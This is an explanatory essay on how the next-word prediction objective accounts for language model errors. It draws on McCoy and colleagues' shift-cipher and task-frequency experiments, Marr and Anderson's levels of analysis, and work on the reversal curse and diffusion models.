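# Explaining language model behaviour by the training objective

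## Training objectives and explanation by purpose

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers choose a training objective instead of writing the model's behaviour by hand. The objective is a quantity that an automatic procedure improves by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers. For most of training, that quantity is the probability the model gives to the next word of an existing text.

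Some researchers use this objective to explain what the finished models do, and especially how they fail. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, call this the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. Their best-known finding is that models make fewer errors when the correct answer is likely text. The approach comes from biology and psychology, where critics have long complained that explanations by purpose are easy to invent and hard to refute.

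### What next-word prediction rewards

Given the words "I wrote a", a language model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A good model gives "letter" and "book" high probabilities and "waffle" a low one. This is called next-word prediction, or autoregression. Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the difference rarely matters for the argument.

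Training starts from random parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into probabilities. The procedure runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction at each position with the word that actually follows, and shifts the parameters so that this word would get a higher probability next time. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single text, in notation close to that of *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), it is

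$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

where $x_k$ is the word at position $k$, $x_{<k}$ stands for all the words before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters. Each word costs minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a word with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.693 nats, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. The probability of a whole text is the product of these word-by-word probabilities, so lowering the loss is the same thing as raising the probability that the model gives to the training text.

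What behaviour does this reward? Suppose that after a certain opening, the next word in the training text is A 70% of the time and B the other 30%. A model that gives A the probability $q$, and B the rest, pays on average

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q).$$

| Probability given to A / B | Average cost (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.389 |

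The average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.7, as setting the derivative to zero shows: $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$. A model that puts 0.9 on A has a slightly lower loss each time A appears, but B appears three times in ten, and the loss is then 2.303 nats instead of 1.204. The loss therefore favours probabilities that match the frequencies in the text and penalises overconfidence, even in the more likely word. The average can fall below 0.611 nats only if earlier text helps distinguish the A cases from the B cases. An ideal predictor is a hypothetical model that reaches the lowest possible loss on the whole training distribution.

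A different scoring rule would reward different behaviour. If training counted only right and wrong guesses, the best policy would be to guess A every time, which would be right 70% of the time. Guessing A and B in proportion to their frequencies would be right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). Someone who knows the text and the scoring rule can therefore work out some of what training favours before looking at any model, and explanations by training objective are based on this kind of reasoning. The reasoning describes the optimum, which a real network, with finite parameters and finite training, only approaches.

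The program produces text by drawing a word from the model's probabilities, adding it to the input and repeating. This simple procedure gives a model many skills because internet text contains examples of many tasks. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model can learn to summarise by predicting what comes after "In summary", and can learn arithmetic from strings like "17 + 34 =".

Language models are first trained to predict the next word over a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, is the longest. Developers then put models through post-training. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is then to maximise these scores, called the reward,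 and no existing text supplies the correct next word. McCoy and colleagues leave the later stages out of their analysis because pretraining is much longer and so, they conjecture, shapes the model more. That is a reasonable place to start, but the length of a stage is an indirect measure of its influence on the model.

### What a teleological explanation is, and three things it is not

A teleological explanation accounts for what a system does by the problem that shaped it. For example, a model gives A a probability of 0.7 because A followed in 70% of the cases in the training text, and training lowered a loss that is smallest when the prediction matches that frequency. This explanation refers to the problem and the text, but not to the inside of the model.

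A teleological explanation of the 0.7 leaves out how the network computes it, which is easy to overlook. A mechanistic explanation would trace how particular parts of the network respond to the opening words and how their effects add up to that number. Two networks with quite different internals could both arrive at 0.7, and the teleological explanation would be the same for both. McCoy and colleagues base their argument on Bayes' rule, which splits a probability into two factors, but in a footnote to *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, they disclaim any suggestion that models actually compute the two factors. They claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that did.

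Saying that training shaped a model to predict text does not imply that the model wants to predict text, or that it represents the loss at all. The objective affected the model during training, by changing its parameters, and no loss is being minimised when the finished model answers a question. Talk of purpose raises similar problems in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists Ernst Mayr's reasons why such talk remains controversial, including that it seems to require causes that lie in the future and that it attributes a mind where there is none. One standard reply, which the encyclopedia also describes, bases claims about function entirely on natural selection. On this view, a trait is there because of what it did for ancestors, and the explanation does not depend on intentions. Past parameter updates can play the same part in explaining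 a language model. Whether some models also have goals in a sense closer to the human one is a separate question that requires separate evidence.

*Function and Teleology*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, compares windshield wipers with hearts. Wipers are on the car because the manufacturer put them there to clear water. On the view the chapter describes, hearts are there because natural selection favoured pumping blood. A language model is an awkward mixture of the two, since people choose the objective deliberately and an automatic process then shapes the model. The objective as implemented explains the model's behaviour, whatever the designers hoped for. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) give an example in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*. Critics complained that DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, had no real grasp of what a paddle or a ball was. But its objective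 was to maximise a numerical reward in the game, not to learn about objects. Hamrick and Mohamed suggest that if the designers wanted such knowledge, perhaps they should have put it in the objective.

### From cash registers to memory to language models

The separation between problem and mechanism goes back to Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision. He argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of explanation. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents inputs and outputs, and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. The implementation level covers how the device physically carries out both.

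Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. It adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into piles, and returning an item cancels its price. The algorithm might be the schoolbook one of adding digits and carrying. The implementation might be gears, transistors, or a child with a pencil.

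Marr thought the top level was the most important, because an algorithm is easier to understand once you know what problem it solves. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight "by studying only feathers". But he also held that the levels are only loosely connected, so some phenomena belong to only one of them. For example, the afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb comes from the physical machinery of the eye, and no analysis of the purpose of vision will explain it.

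Marr's four conditions for the cash register don't quite define addition, although he calls it a theorem that they do. A register that writes prices in binary and adds them column by column without carrying would meet all four conditions (ringing up an item again refunds it), yet it would charge 6 for goods priced at 3 and 5, and nothing for two identical items. A further condition is needed to rule it out. If the conditions for a problem this simple can fail to determine the behaviour, a training objective may fail to do so too.

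In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, Anderson (1988) turned Marr's idea into a method for psychology called rational analysis, which he developed further in his book *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). The theorist first specifies the goal of the cognitive system, the environment it is adapted to, and its computational limits, assuming as little as possible about those limits. The theorist then derives the best possible behaviour from these assumptions, compares it with experimental results, and revises the assumptions if the predictions are wrong.

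Anderson's main example is human memory. He treats it as a retrieval system, like a library, that cannot know for certain which item a situation calls for. The best it can do is estimate the probability $P$ that each memory is needed, try the likeliest first, and stop when

$$P \, C_R < (1-P) \, C_P$$

where $C_R$ is the cost of missing a memory that was needed and $C_P$ the cost of fetching one that was not. To estimate $P$, Anderson borrowed a model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity and interest in them fades with time. Out of this came both the way people's recall speeds up with practice and the way they forget, with nothing assumed about brain processes.

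Anderson noted that evolution often fails to optimise, and he treated the optimality of minds as a hypothesis to be judged by its predictions. He also thought it an advantage that his assumptions concern the environment, where other people can check them. In one such check, reported in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, words recurred in *New York Times* headlines in roughly the pattern that the memory model assumes. According to the same article, most rational analyses lack hard evidence of this sort, so critics can object that the theorist made up an environment to fit the data.

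McCoy and colleagues apply Anderson's three parts to machine learning. The goal becomes the training task, next-word prediction; the environment becomes the training distribution, internet text; and the computational limits become the architecture, a type of neural network called a transformer. The problem that shaped a language model is therefore to predict the next word of internet text using the mechanisms available to a transformer.

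In one respect, the method fits language models better than it fits people. A psychologist has to guess what memory is for, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) observes that the objective of an AI system is one of the few things we understand well about it, because humans wrote it down. The environment is harder to know because, as the paper also notes, the training data of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that made them. Outside researchers therefore have to use public collections of text to estimate how common a word or task was in training.

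### The nutcracker's memory

In their preprint, McCoy and colleagues use a case from biology to illustrate a good explanation of this kind. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, buries thousands of pine seeds each year and digs them up months later. The related scrub jays also store seeds but depend on them much less. If the problem of finding buried food shaped the birds' memory, nutcrackers should remember places better than scrub jays do.

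*Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* reviews the experiments in which Balda, Kamil and others tested this. In the first, from 1989, birds hid seeds in a room with 180 holes in the floor, with either 90 or 15 of them open, and searched for the seeds a week later. Nutcrackers found their seeds more accurately than scrub jays under both conditions. So did pinyon jays, which are close relatives of scrub jays but rely heavily on stored seeds, as nutcrackers do. The pinyon jay result is perhaps more telling, because the birds' accuracy matched their reliance on stored seeds rather than their ancestry.

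A later experiment bears on whether nutcrackers are just cleverer than jays, or calmer in a laboratory. Birds saw a coloured spot on a screen and, after a delay, had to peck the other colour to get food. The species did not differ significantly on this task. When the same birds had to remember the spot's location, nutcrackers did far better than the three jay species tested. A general advantage should have shown up in both tasks. However, the pinyon jays did no better on location than the scrub jays, which the hypothesis did not predict. *A comparison of four corvid species* (Gould-Beierle, 2000) also found that scrub jays and pinyon jays outperformed nutcrackers in a maze that tested memory for places.

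Balda and Kamil's work is a good example of explanation by purpose, though it leaves some questions open. They stated in advance which species should do better and at what, so the test results could contradict their predictions, and some did. It is tempting to skip that step with language models, because the objective and the behaviour are both known and it takes little effort to think of a story that connects them. This raises the question of when "it was trained to do X" explains why a model does Y.

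## The argument from next-word prediction to a pattern of errors

McCoy and colleagues try to do for language models what Balda and Kamil did for birds. They start from next-word prediction and derive in advance which questions should produce more errors. Their short derivation depends almost entirely on the claim that a trained network rarely gets its probabilities exactly right.

Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq". People in puzzle forums use rot-13 to hide hints from readers who don't want them. McCoy and colleagues predicted that a model's accuracy at decoding a message would depend on how common the answer is as English, even though decoding is mechanical and each message has exactly one right answer.

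### From Bayes' rule to a lean towards likely text

Take the instructions and the enciphered message as the input, and the decoded message as the output. McCoy and colleagues frame the model's task as finding the output with the highest probability given the input. Bayes' rule splits that probability up:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}$$

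The denominator is the same for every candidate answer, so only two factors affect the comparison. The prior, $P(\text{output})$, is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. The likelihood, $P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})$, is how probable the input would be if that answer were correct. With a cipher, every wrong answer has a likelihood of zero, which rules it out however high its prior. But neural networks seldom produce probabilities of exactly zero or one, and when a wrong answer's likelihood is even slightly above zero, its prior affects the comparison.

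One message that GPT-4 had to decode read "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose, for illustration, that these are the only two candidates and that "changed" is 50 times as likely in this sentence. Suppose also that the model's likelihoods for the enciphered word are 0.90 if the answer is "chanted" and 0.05 if it is "changed". The probability of the right answer is then

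$$\frac{0.90 \times 1}{0.90 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 50} = \frac{0.90}{3.40} \approx 0.26.$$

The cipher favours the right word by 18 to 1, but the prior favours the wrong one by 50 to 1. The table repeats the calculation for other likelihoods and for the opposite case, in which "changed" is the right word.

| Likelihood for right / wrong word | Probability of right answer if it is "chanted" | Probability of right answer if it is "changed" |
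|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 / 0.005 | 80% | 99.99% |
| 0.90 / 0.05 | 26% | 99.9% |
| equal | 2% | 98% |

The prior affects the answer only when the likelihoods are inexact. The same amount of noise in them then greatly reduces accuracy when the right word has a low prior probability, but barely reduces it when that probability is high.

These percentages measure the model's confidence, not its accuracy. Whether the model picks the most probable word depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, and not on next-word prediction itself. McCoy and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always outputs the most likely next word. In the simple two-word case, a model with 26% confidence in the right word is then wrong every time, and one with 80% confidence is right every time. The right word comes out whenever the likelihoods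 favour it by more than the prior odds against it, here 50 to 1. A set of sentences containing unlikely words should therefore produce more failures.

The "chanted" sentence comes from a test in which McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but improbable one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one, which was correct. "Chanted" is an ambiguous example because rot-13 swaps *t* and *g*, and a model that copied the fifth letter instead of decoding it would also write "changed". Copying can't explain other errors that McCoy and colleagues list, such as "own" for "owl" and "others" for "otters", and a bias toward likely text explains those better.

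### Output, task and input

The prediction about output probability follows from the table. At any given level of noise, accuracy should be higher when the right answer is likely text.

Task probability, which is how often the training text illustrates a task, affects how noisy the likelihoods are. Rot-12 is no more complicated than rot-13, but rot-13 is over 100 times as common in internet text, so a model trains on far fewer examples of rot-12 and its likelihoods for that task should be noisier. In the extreme case, shown in the bottom row of the table, the likelihoods no longer distinguish between candidates and the output should be probable English. Something close to this happened when GPT-4 had to decode a rot-10 message about a doctor of humanities who founded a university and instead produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

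Rare inputs should also make the likelihood estimates less accurate, because the model has had less training on them. McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to matter least of the three factors, since it should matter only where a model has to learn about inputs one at a time. No rule leads from a person's name to their birthday, so that particular birthday must have appeared in the training data. But making an acronym from the first letters of seven words works the same way for rare words as for common ones, and networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble old ones. They have more trouble with new tasks, so task probability should matter more often. Output probability has the broadest effect because it matters whenever the model has any uncertainty about the answer.

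Rot-13 provides a check on this ranking. Because 13 is half of 26, encoding and decoding are the same operation. Encoding turns likely text into gibberish, while decoding does the reverse. If input probability mattered more, GPT-4 should be better at encoding, but McCoy and colleagues found that it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. However, GPT-4 may have had more practice at decoding, because it was trained from left to right and web pages may show an enciphered message before its solution more often than after it. Task probability would then explain some of the gap.

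According to all these predictions, one kind of question is harder for a language model than another, but a model may still be able to answer the harder kind. Simple prompts are therefore good enough for testing the predictions, provided that both kinds of question get the same prompt. A model that scores 100% on both kinds, or zero on both, does not refute them. That is reasonable for a claim about which kind of question produces more errors, but it narrows what could count as a refutation. A critic would need a model that makes a fair number of errors and makes them as often on questions with likely answers as on questions with unlikely ones.

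Some individual errors contradict the prediction from output probability. Given a rot-2 message whose correct decoding began "This decision was influenced", GPT-4 wrote "This decryption was engineered", even though "decryption" is much less common than "decision". McCoy and colleagues attribute the error to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and so made related words more likely in the answer. Since the instructions are part of the input, Bayes' rule can accommodate this error as a distortion of the likelihood. But it can accommodate any error by assigning it to either the prior or the likelihood. The prediction is testable only because McCoy and colleagues measured output probability separately, using the older model GPT-2, and so could not decide which answers were likely after seeing the mistakes.

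### Why the errors should lean that way

Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, including those of a system that makes no mistakes or makes different ones. A network with inexact likelihoods might equally write a non-word such as "chamted". The argument must also assume that when the decoding goes wrong, the model still has what it learned about ordinary English and falls back on it. This is plausible because the training text contains far more ordinary prose than ciphers.

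There is also evidence that neural networks fail in this way quite generally. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and then gave them inputs increasingly unlike the training examples, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and unfamiliar product reviews. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions moved towards the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, that guess is the overall frequency of each label. In the earlier example, that would be 70% for A and 30% for B.

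Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the network's later layers, which lets terms that don't depend on the input dominate the result. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. Their networks classified images and reviews or estimated quantities, and none generated text, so the support for the argument about language models is indirect.

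*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) gives more direct evidence. GPT-4 had to decode seven-letter words by writing out each decoded letter and then the whole word, so the letters can be compared with the final answer. If the letters are S, T, A, Z and the answer is "STAY", the model did the decoding and something else changed the result. For each cipher, 100 of the correct answers were common words like "mariner" and 100 were nonsense like "xcbrouw".

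| Cipher and type of answer | All letters right | …but final word wrong | Some letter wrong | …but final word right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, likely words | 26 | 7 | 74 | 34 |
| Shift of 4, unlikely strings | 21 | 14 | 79 | 1 |
| Shift of 13, likely words | 16 | 1 | 84 | 55 |
| Shift of 13, unlikely strings | 16 | 9 | 84 | 19 |

Even when GPT-4 had written out every letter correctly, it gave a wrong final answer for more than half of the unlikely strings, but much less often for the likely words. This bias toward likely words helped when the letters contained a mistake, because it often turned the faulty sequence back into the correct common word. Some cells have small counts, but the pattern is what the argument predicts.

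Prabhakar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, and it was nearly perfect, so it could do the basic reasoning. By this argument, the number version should be easier because the model has had plenty of practice at arithmetic and because a sequence of numbers has no similar, familiar word that the model might produce instead.

An ideal predictor would decode the cipher correctly, as the top row of the table shows, at least if the messages in the training text are free of typing errors. If one in a thousand writers who meant "changed" typed "chanted", even an ideal predictor would give "chanted" only about 95%. The training objective penalises the error, since a model that gives the right word a probability of 0.26 has a loss of 1.3 nats on that word, while an exact model would have none.

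The error persists because enciphered passages are rare, and a network of limited size improves most on common text. Training to predict the next word therefore explains only part of the error. The network also learned to do this imperfectly, and the composition of the training text determines where the imperfections are largest. This is consistent with the approach of McCoy and colleagues, who include the training text and the network's limits in their definition of the problem. However, imperfect learning can also cause failures unrelated to text probability.

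### What left-to-right prediction adds

The derivation makes no assumption about the order in which a model predicts words. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect sensitivity to the probability of word sequences in any system that models text, and sensitivity to task probability in any system that learns statistically. Later training does not necessarily remove the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, which had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, still did better on likely answers. Finding out what autoregression contributes requires looking at models that learn from text with a different objective.

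BERT is one such model. It is trained to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides, which is called masked language modelling. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested BERT on the strict English rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb. They used grammatical but meaningless sentences such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", in which only the subject determines whether "review" or "reviews" is right.

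BERT chose the wrong form 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common in the training text, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

Wei and colleagues then showed that frequency causes these errors. They removed every sentence containing 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put sentences back in controlled numbers, and trained new copies of BERT. With the frequency of the right form held constant, errors increased as the wrong form became more common. A separate classifier could identify from BERT's internal states whether a verb form was singular or plural, about equally well however unequal the frequencies were, so the network contained the relevant information even when BERT chose the wrong form. This closely resembles writing "changed" for "chanted", although BERT never learned to predict text from left to right. The resemblance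 is limited because BERT only had to choose between two forms of one word, not write a sentence.

Diffusion language models come closer to the systems that McCoy and colleagues tested, because they also generate whole texts. They start from a text made up entirely of blanks and fill it in over several steps. In training, they see passages with a random share of the words hidden. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes the main difference as one of order: both kinds of model break the probability of a text into a product of simpler probabilities, one from left to right and the other in random order. For two words, this is

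$$P(x_1, x_2) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1) = P(x_2)\,P(x_1 \mid x_2).$$

The two products are equal, so ideal predictors of the two kinds would assign the same probability to every text. Any difference in their behaviour must again come from imperfect learning.

A left-to-right model trained on a fact in one order, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey through Time*", often can't answer "Who directed *A Journey through Time*?" Researchers call this well-documented failure the reversal curse. The training objective explains it quite directly, because the training sentence requires the model to predict the film from the name, but never the name from the film.

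*Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the two kinds of model on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. GPT-4o, a left-to-right model, supplied the next line 82.7% of the time and the preceding line only 34.3% of the time. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, scored 48.8% and 42.4%. LLaDA had much less training, which helps explain why it did worse on the next line and makes its lead on the preceding line more striking.

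The models in the poem test differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the objective. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, ran a more controlled comparison with invented facts. Most facts appeared in both orders during training, so a model could learn that they were reversible. The test used facts that had appeared in only one order. Models trained on next-word prediction scored close to 0% on the reversed questions. Masked models scored 100% on the simplest dataset, 86.4% on fictional celebrities and 60.2% on nonsense words. But when Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first name in the training sentences, so that the masked models never had to predict it, their scores fell to 0% on all three datasets.

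They also tried a mixed method that kept next-word prediction but changed the text. The model received a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out and then had to predict the full sentence word by word, which sometimes meant predicting the first name after seeing the second. This raised the score from near zero to 45% on the celebrities and 99.5% on the simplest dataset. So the reversal curse occurs because ordinary text, read from left to right, seldom requires the prediction that the reversed question needs, and not because of left-to-right prediction by itself.

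Even a masking objective doesn't fully explain why a model does better on reversed questions. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that filling the blank in "___ is B" trains a model to predict A from a B on its right, whereas the reversed question, "B is ___", has B on the left. In a simplified one-layer network, they show that B adds $\alpha_{i,j} Y_{A,B}$ to the score for A, where $Y_{A,B}$ is the strength of the stored link from B to A and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from the blank at position $i$ to the word at position $j$. The stored link doesn't depend on position, so training in one order strengthens a link that the model can also use in the other. The result relies on a particular way of encoding word positions, so the architecture is partly responsible for the better reversal.

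The effects that McCoy and colleagues group together as embers of autoregression thus seem to have different sources. Any imperfect model of text should favour likely answers, while a gap between forward and backward recall depends on which words the model had to predict from which others. If that is right, replacing next-word prediction with diffusion would narrow the recall gap but leave errors like "own" for "owl" in place. Models that could be used to test this already exist. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a stronger successor to LLaDA, also with 8 billion parameters. The cleanest test would be to train a diffusion model and a left-to-right model on the same text and give both the same enciphered sentences.

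## Experiments on whether errors follow text probability

McCoy and colleagues tested their predictions on models from 2023 and early 2024. Those models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The older models are still useful for testing the explanation, because a prediction about where errors fall can only be checked on a model that makes errors.

### Eleven simple tasks

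McCoy and colleagues tested models on eleven tasks that are easy to describe: decoding shift ciphers, reversing lists of words, swapping each article in a sentence with the word before it, counting items, forming acronyms, sorting words, translating into and out of Pig Latin, applying a linear function, multiplying three-digit numbers, encoding text by moving each letter one key to the right on a keyboard, and giving the birthdays of public figures. Every task except birthdays has a fixed procedure that leads to the one right answer, and a program that followed it would do equally well on sensible sentences and on gibberish.

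McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. They gave each model a plain request, with an example where the task might be unclear. They chose tasks they expected the models to do badly on, so that there would be errors to study.

The tasks that use whole sentences have 100 ordinary, 100 odd and 100 scrambled ones. The ordinary sentences came from Global Voices, a news service. Another language model made the odd sentences by replacing some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones. The scrambled sentences are the odd ones with all but the first and last words shuffled. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The odd and scrambled sets contain the same words, so if a model does worse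 on the scrambled set, word order must be the reason.

Likely and unlikely sentences may also differ in length, or in how likely the input is. McCoy and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. In simplified form, the model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 \log P(\text{output}) + b_2 \log P(\text{input}) + b_3 L_{\text{in}} + b_4 L_{\text{out}}$$

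where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and the two $L$ terms are the lengths of input and output. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The prediction about output probability is that $b_1$ is positive.

Models receive text as tokens rather than letters, but a lack of spelling information does not seem to explain their errors on tasks that involve letters, such as ciphers. In McCoy and colleagues' preprint, GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of 1,000 single-token words correctly and GPT-4 spelled 99.9%. The effects were also just as large for reversing the order of words and swapping articles, which require no knowledge of spelling.

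### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4 did better on likely answers in all five tasks that varied them.

| Task | Most likely answers | Least likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Acronyms from first letters | 76% | 67% |

The acronym gap is small, but there even the least likely answers were real words, such as "Gamelin", and not scrambled sentences.

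Output probability had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 25 comparisons, which covered five models on five tasks. One exception was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, which scored 0% on every set and so could not have shown an effect. The other, Claude 3 on acronyms (P = 0.38), is harder to dismiss.

Article swapping shows the largest drop, but it isn't the cleanest evidence because its input and output are almost the same text, so the regression could not separate the effects of their probabilities. McCoy and colleagues concluded from extra experiments that the output was probably responsible. GPT-4's mistakes suggest another possible cause. Given a scrambled sentence beginning "It few with it to lying take", it wrote "It flew with a few kinds to take the lying", and carried on in the same way. It may have been biased towards likely text, or it may have treated the task as unscrambling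 a sentence, which is a much more common puzzle. In the second case, the drop would be partly an effect of task probability.

When asked to count letters, GPT-4 answered 30 both when there were 30 and when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. Over lists of 1 to 100 letters, GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how common the right number was and 0.76 with the size of that number. (A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly.) For counting words, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.70. Accuracy followed frequency more closely than size in four of the five models, but not in Llama 3.

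GPT-4's high accuracy at 30 could come from guessing rather than better counting, because a model that guesses a round number whenever it is unsure will be right when the answer happens to be round. A prior should have this effect, raising accuracy on likely answers and lowering it on their neighbours. To rule out size as the cause, McCoy and colleagues compared accuracy on numbers at least twice as common as those one or two places away with accuracy on these neighbours, which have the same average size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did much better on the common numbers.

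### Common and rare versions of a task

To test task probability, McCoy and colleagues paired common tasks with rare ones that seemed no more complicated. They invented some of the rare ones, such as Boar Etruscan, which works like Pig Latin but adds "uv" instead of "ay". These are GPT-4's scores from the preprint:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym from first letters | 76% | Acronym from second letters | 3% |
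| Sorting alphabetically | 80% | Sorting in reverse | 32% |
| Encoding into Pig Latin | 39% | Encoding into Boar Etruscan | 13% |
| Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 | 33% | Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 | 0% |

The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so pairs of numbers that fit it appear all over the internet.

The shift ciphers best separate the effect of text probability from that of difficulty. Some of the other rare versions may really be harder. Reciting the alphabet backwards is difficult for people too, and McCoy and colleagues did not test people on these tasks. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the most common shifts are 13, 1 and 3. A shift of 13 is common because puzzle forums use it, 1 because it is the simplest example, and 3 because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and 2% with a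 shift of 2. No plausible measure of difficulty makes 2 harder than both 1 and 3. GPT-4 got at least half of the sentences right for each of the three common shifts and less than 3% for every other shift.

However, frequency doesn't explain how GPT-4's performance ranks across the common shifts. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained fewer forums and more explanations of ciphers than C4 does. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and outside researchers can't check it.

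On shift ciphers, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 21% at a shift of 13 and zero at other shifts. McCoy and colleagues found that Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, although its accuracy was still much higher at 13. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero on ciphers overall, so their results provide little evidence about whether errors follow text probability.

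When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, its answer was usually far from the correct sentence. Its answers for a shift of 10 were on average 68 single-letter edits away, compared with about 3 for a shift of 13. Many of these wrong answers were famous lines, such as the Hamlet soliloquy mentioned earlier, a saying about excellence being a habit that is often attributed to Aristotle, and the typing exercise about the quick brown fox, with a sheep added. Such fluent, familiar sentences fit the argument from Bayes' rule, whereas strings of random letters would have counted against it.

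Pig Latin has several real variants, which differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel. In another public collection of text, McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the variant with "way", 46 with "ay", 26 with "yay" and 8 with "hay". GPT-4's accuracy at encoding followed the same order, falling from 42% for the most common variant to 23% for the rarest. In one example, GPT-4 had to turn "in" into "inyay", "inhay" or "insay", depending on the variant, but wrote "inay" every time. The effect of a variant's frequency on encoding accuracy was significant for every model except Llama 3. For decoding, it was significant only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

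The sorting experiment also uses number sorting as a control. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, but for numbers, descending order is mentioned only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. If accuracy depends on frequency, and not just on whether the order is reversed, direction should make little difference when a model sorts numbers. GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

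One result from the linear functions fits less well. Telling GPT-4 that it was converting Celsius to Fahrenheit improved its accuracy, as one would expect if it had learned the function from temperatures. But accuracy also improved when the prompt opened with a sentence saying that the task was to return an answer based on an input. McCoy and colleagues could find no useful information in that sentence. They take the result as a sign that models are sensitive to wording in general. This is true, but it would be consistent with almost any outcome.

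### Rare inputs

McCoy and colleagues predicted that input probability would matter less than output probability, and it did. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences into rot-13, 10% of odd ones and 11% of scrambled ones. For reversal, Pig Latin and acronyms, input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4. In two of the four counting comparisons, the difference was in the opposite direction to the one expected: GPT-4 was a little better at counting emojis than letters, and GPT-3.5 was a little better at counting rare words than common ones.

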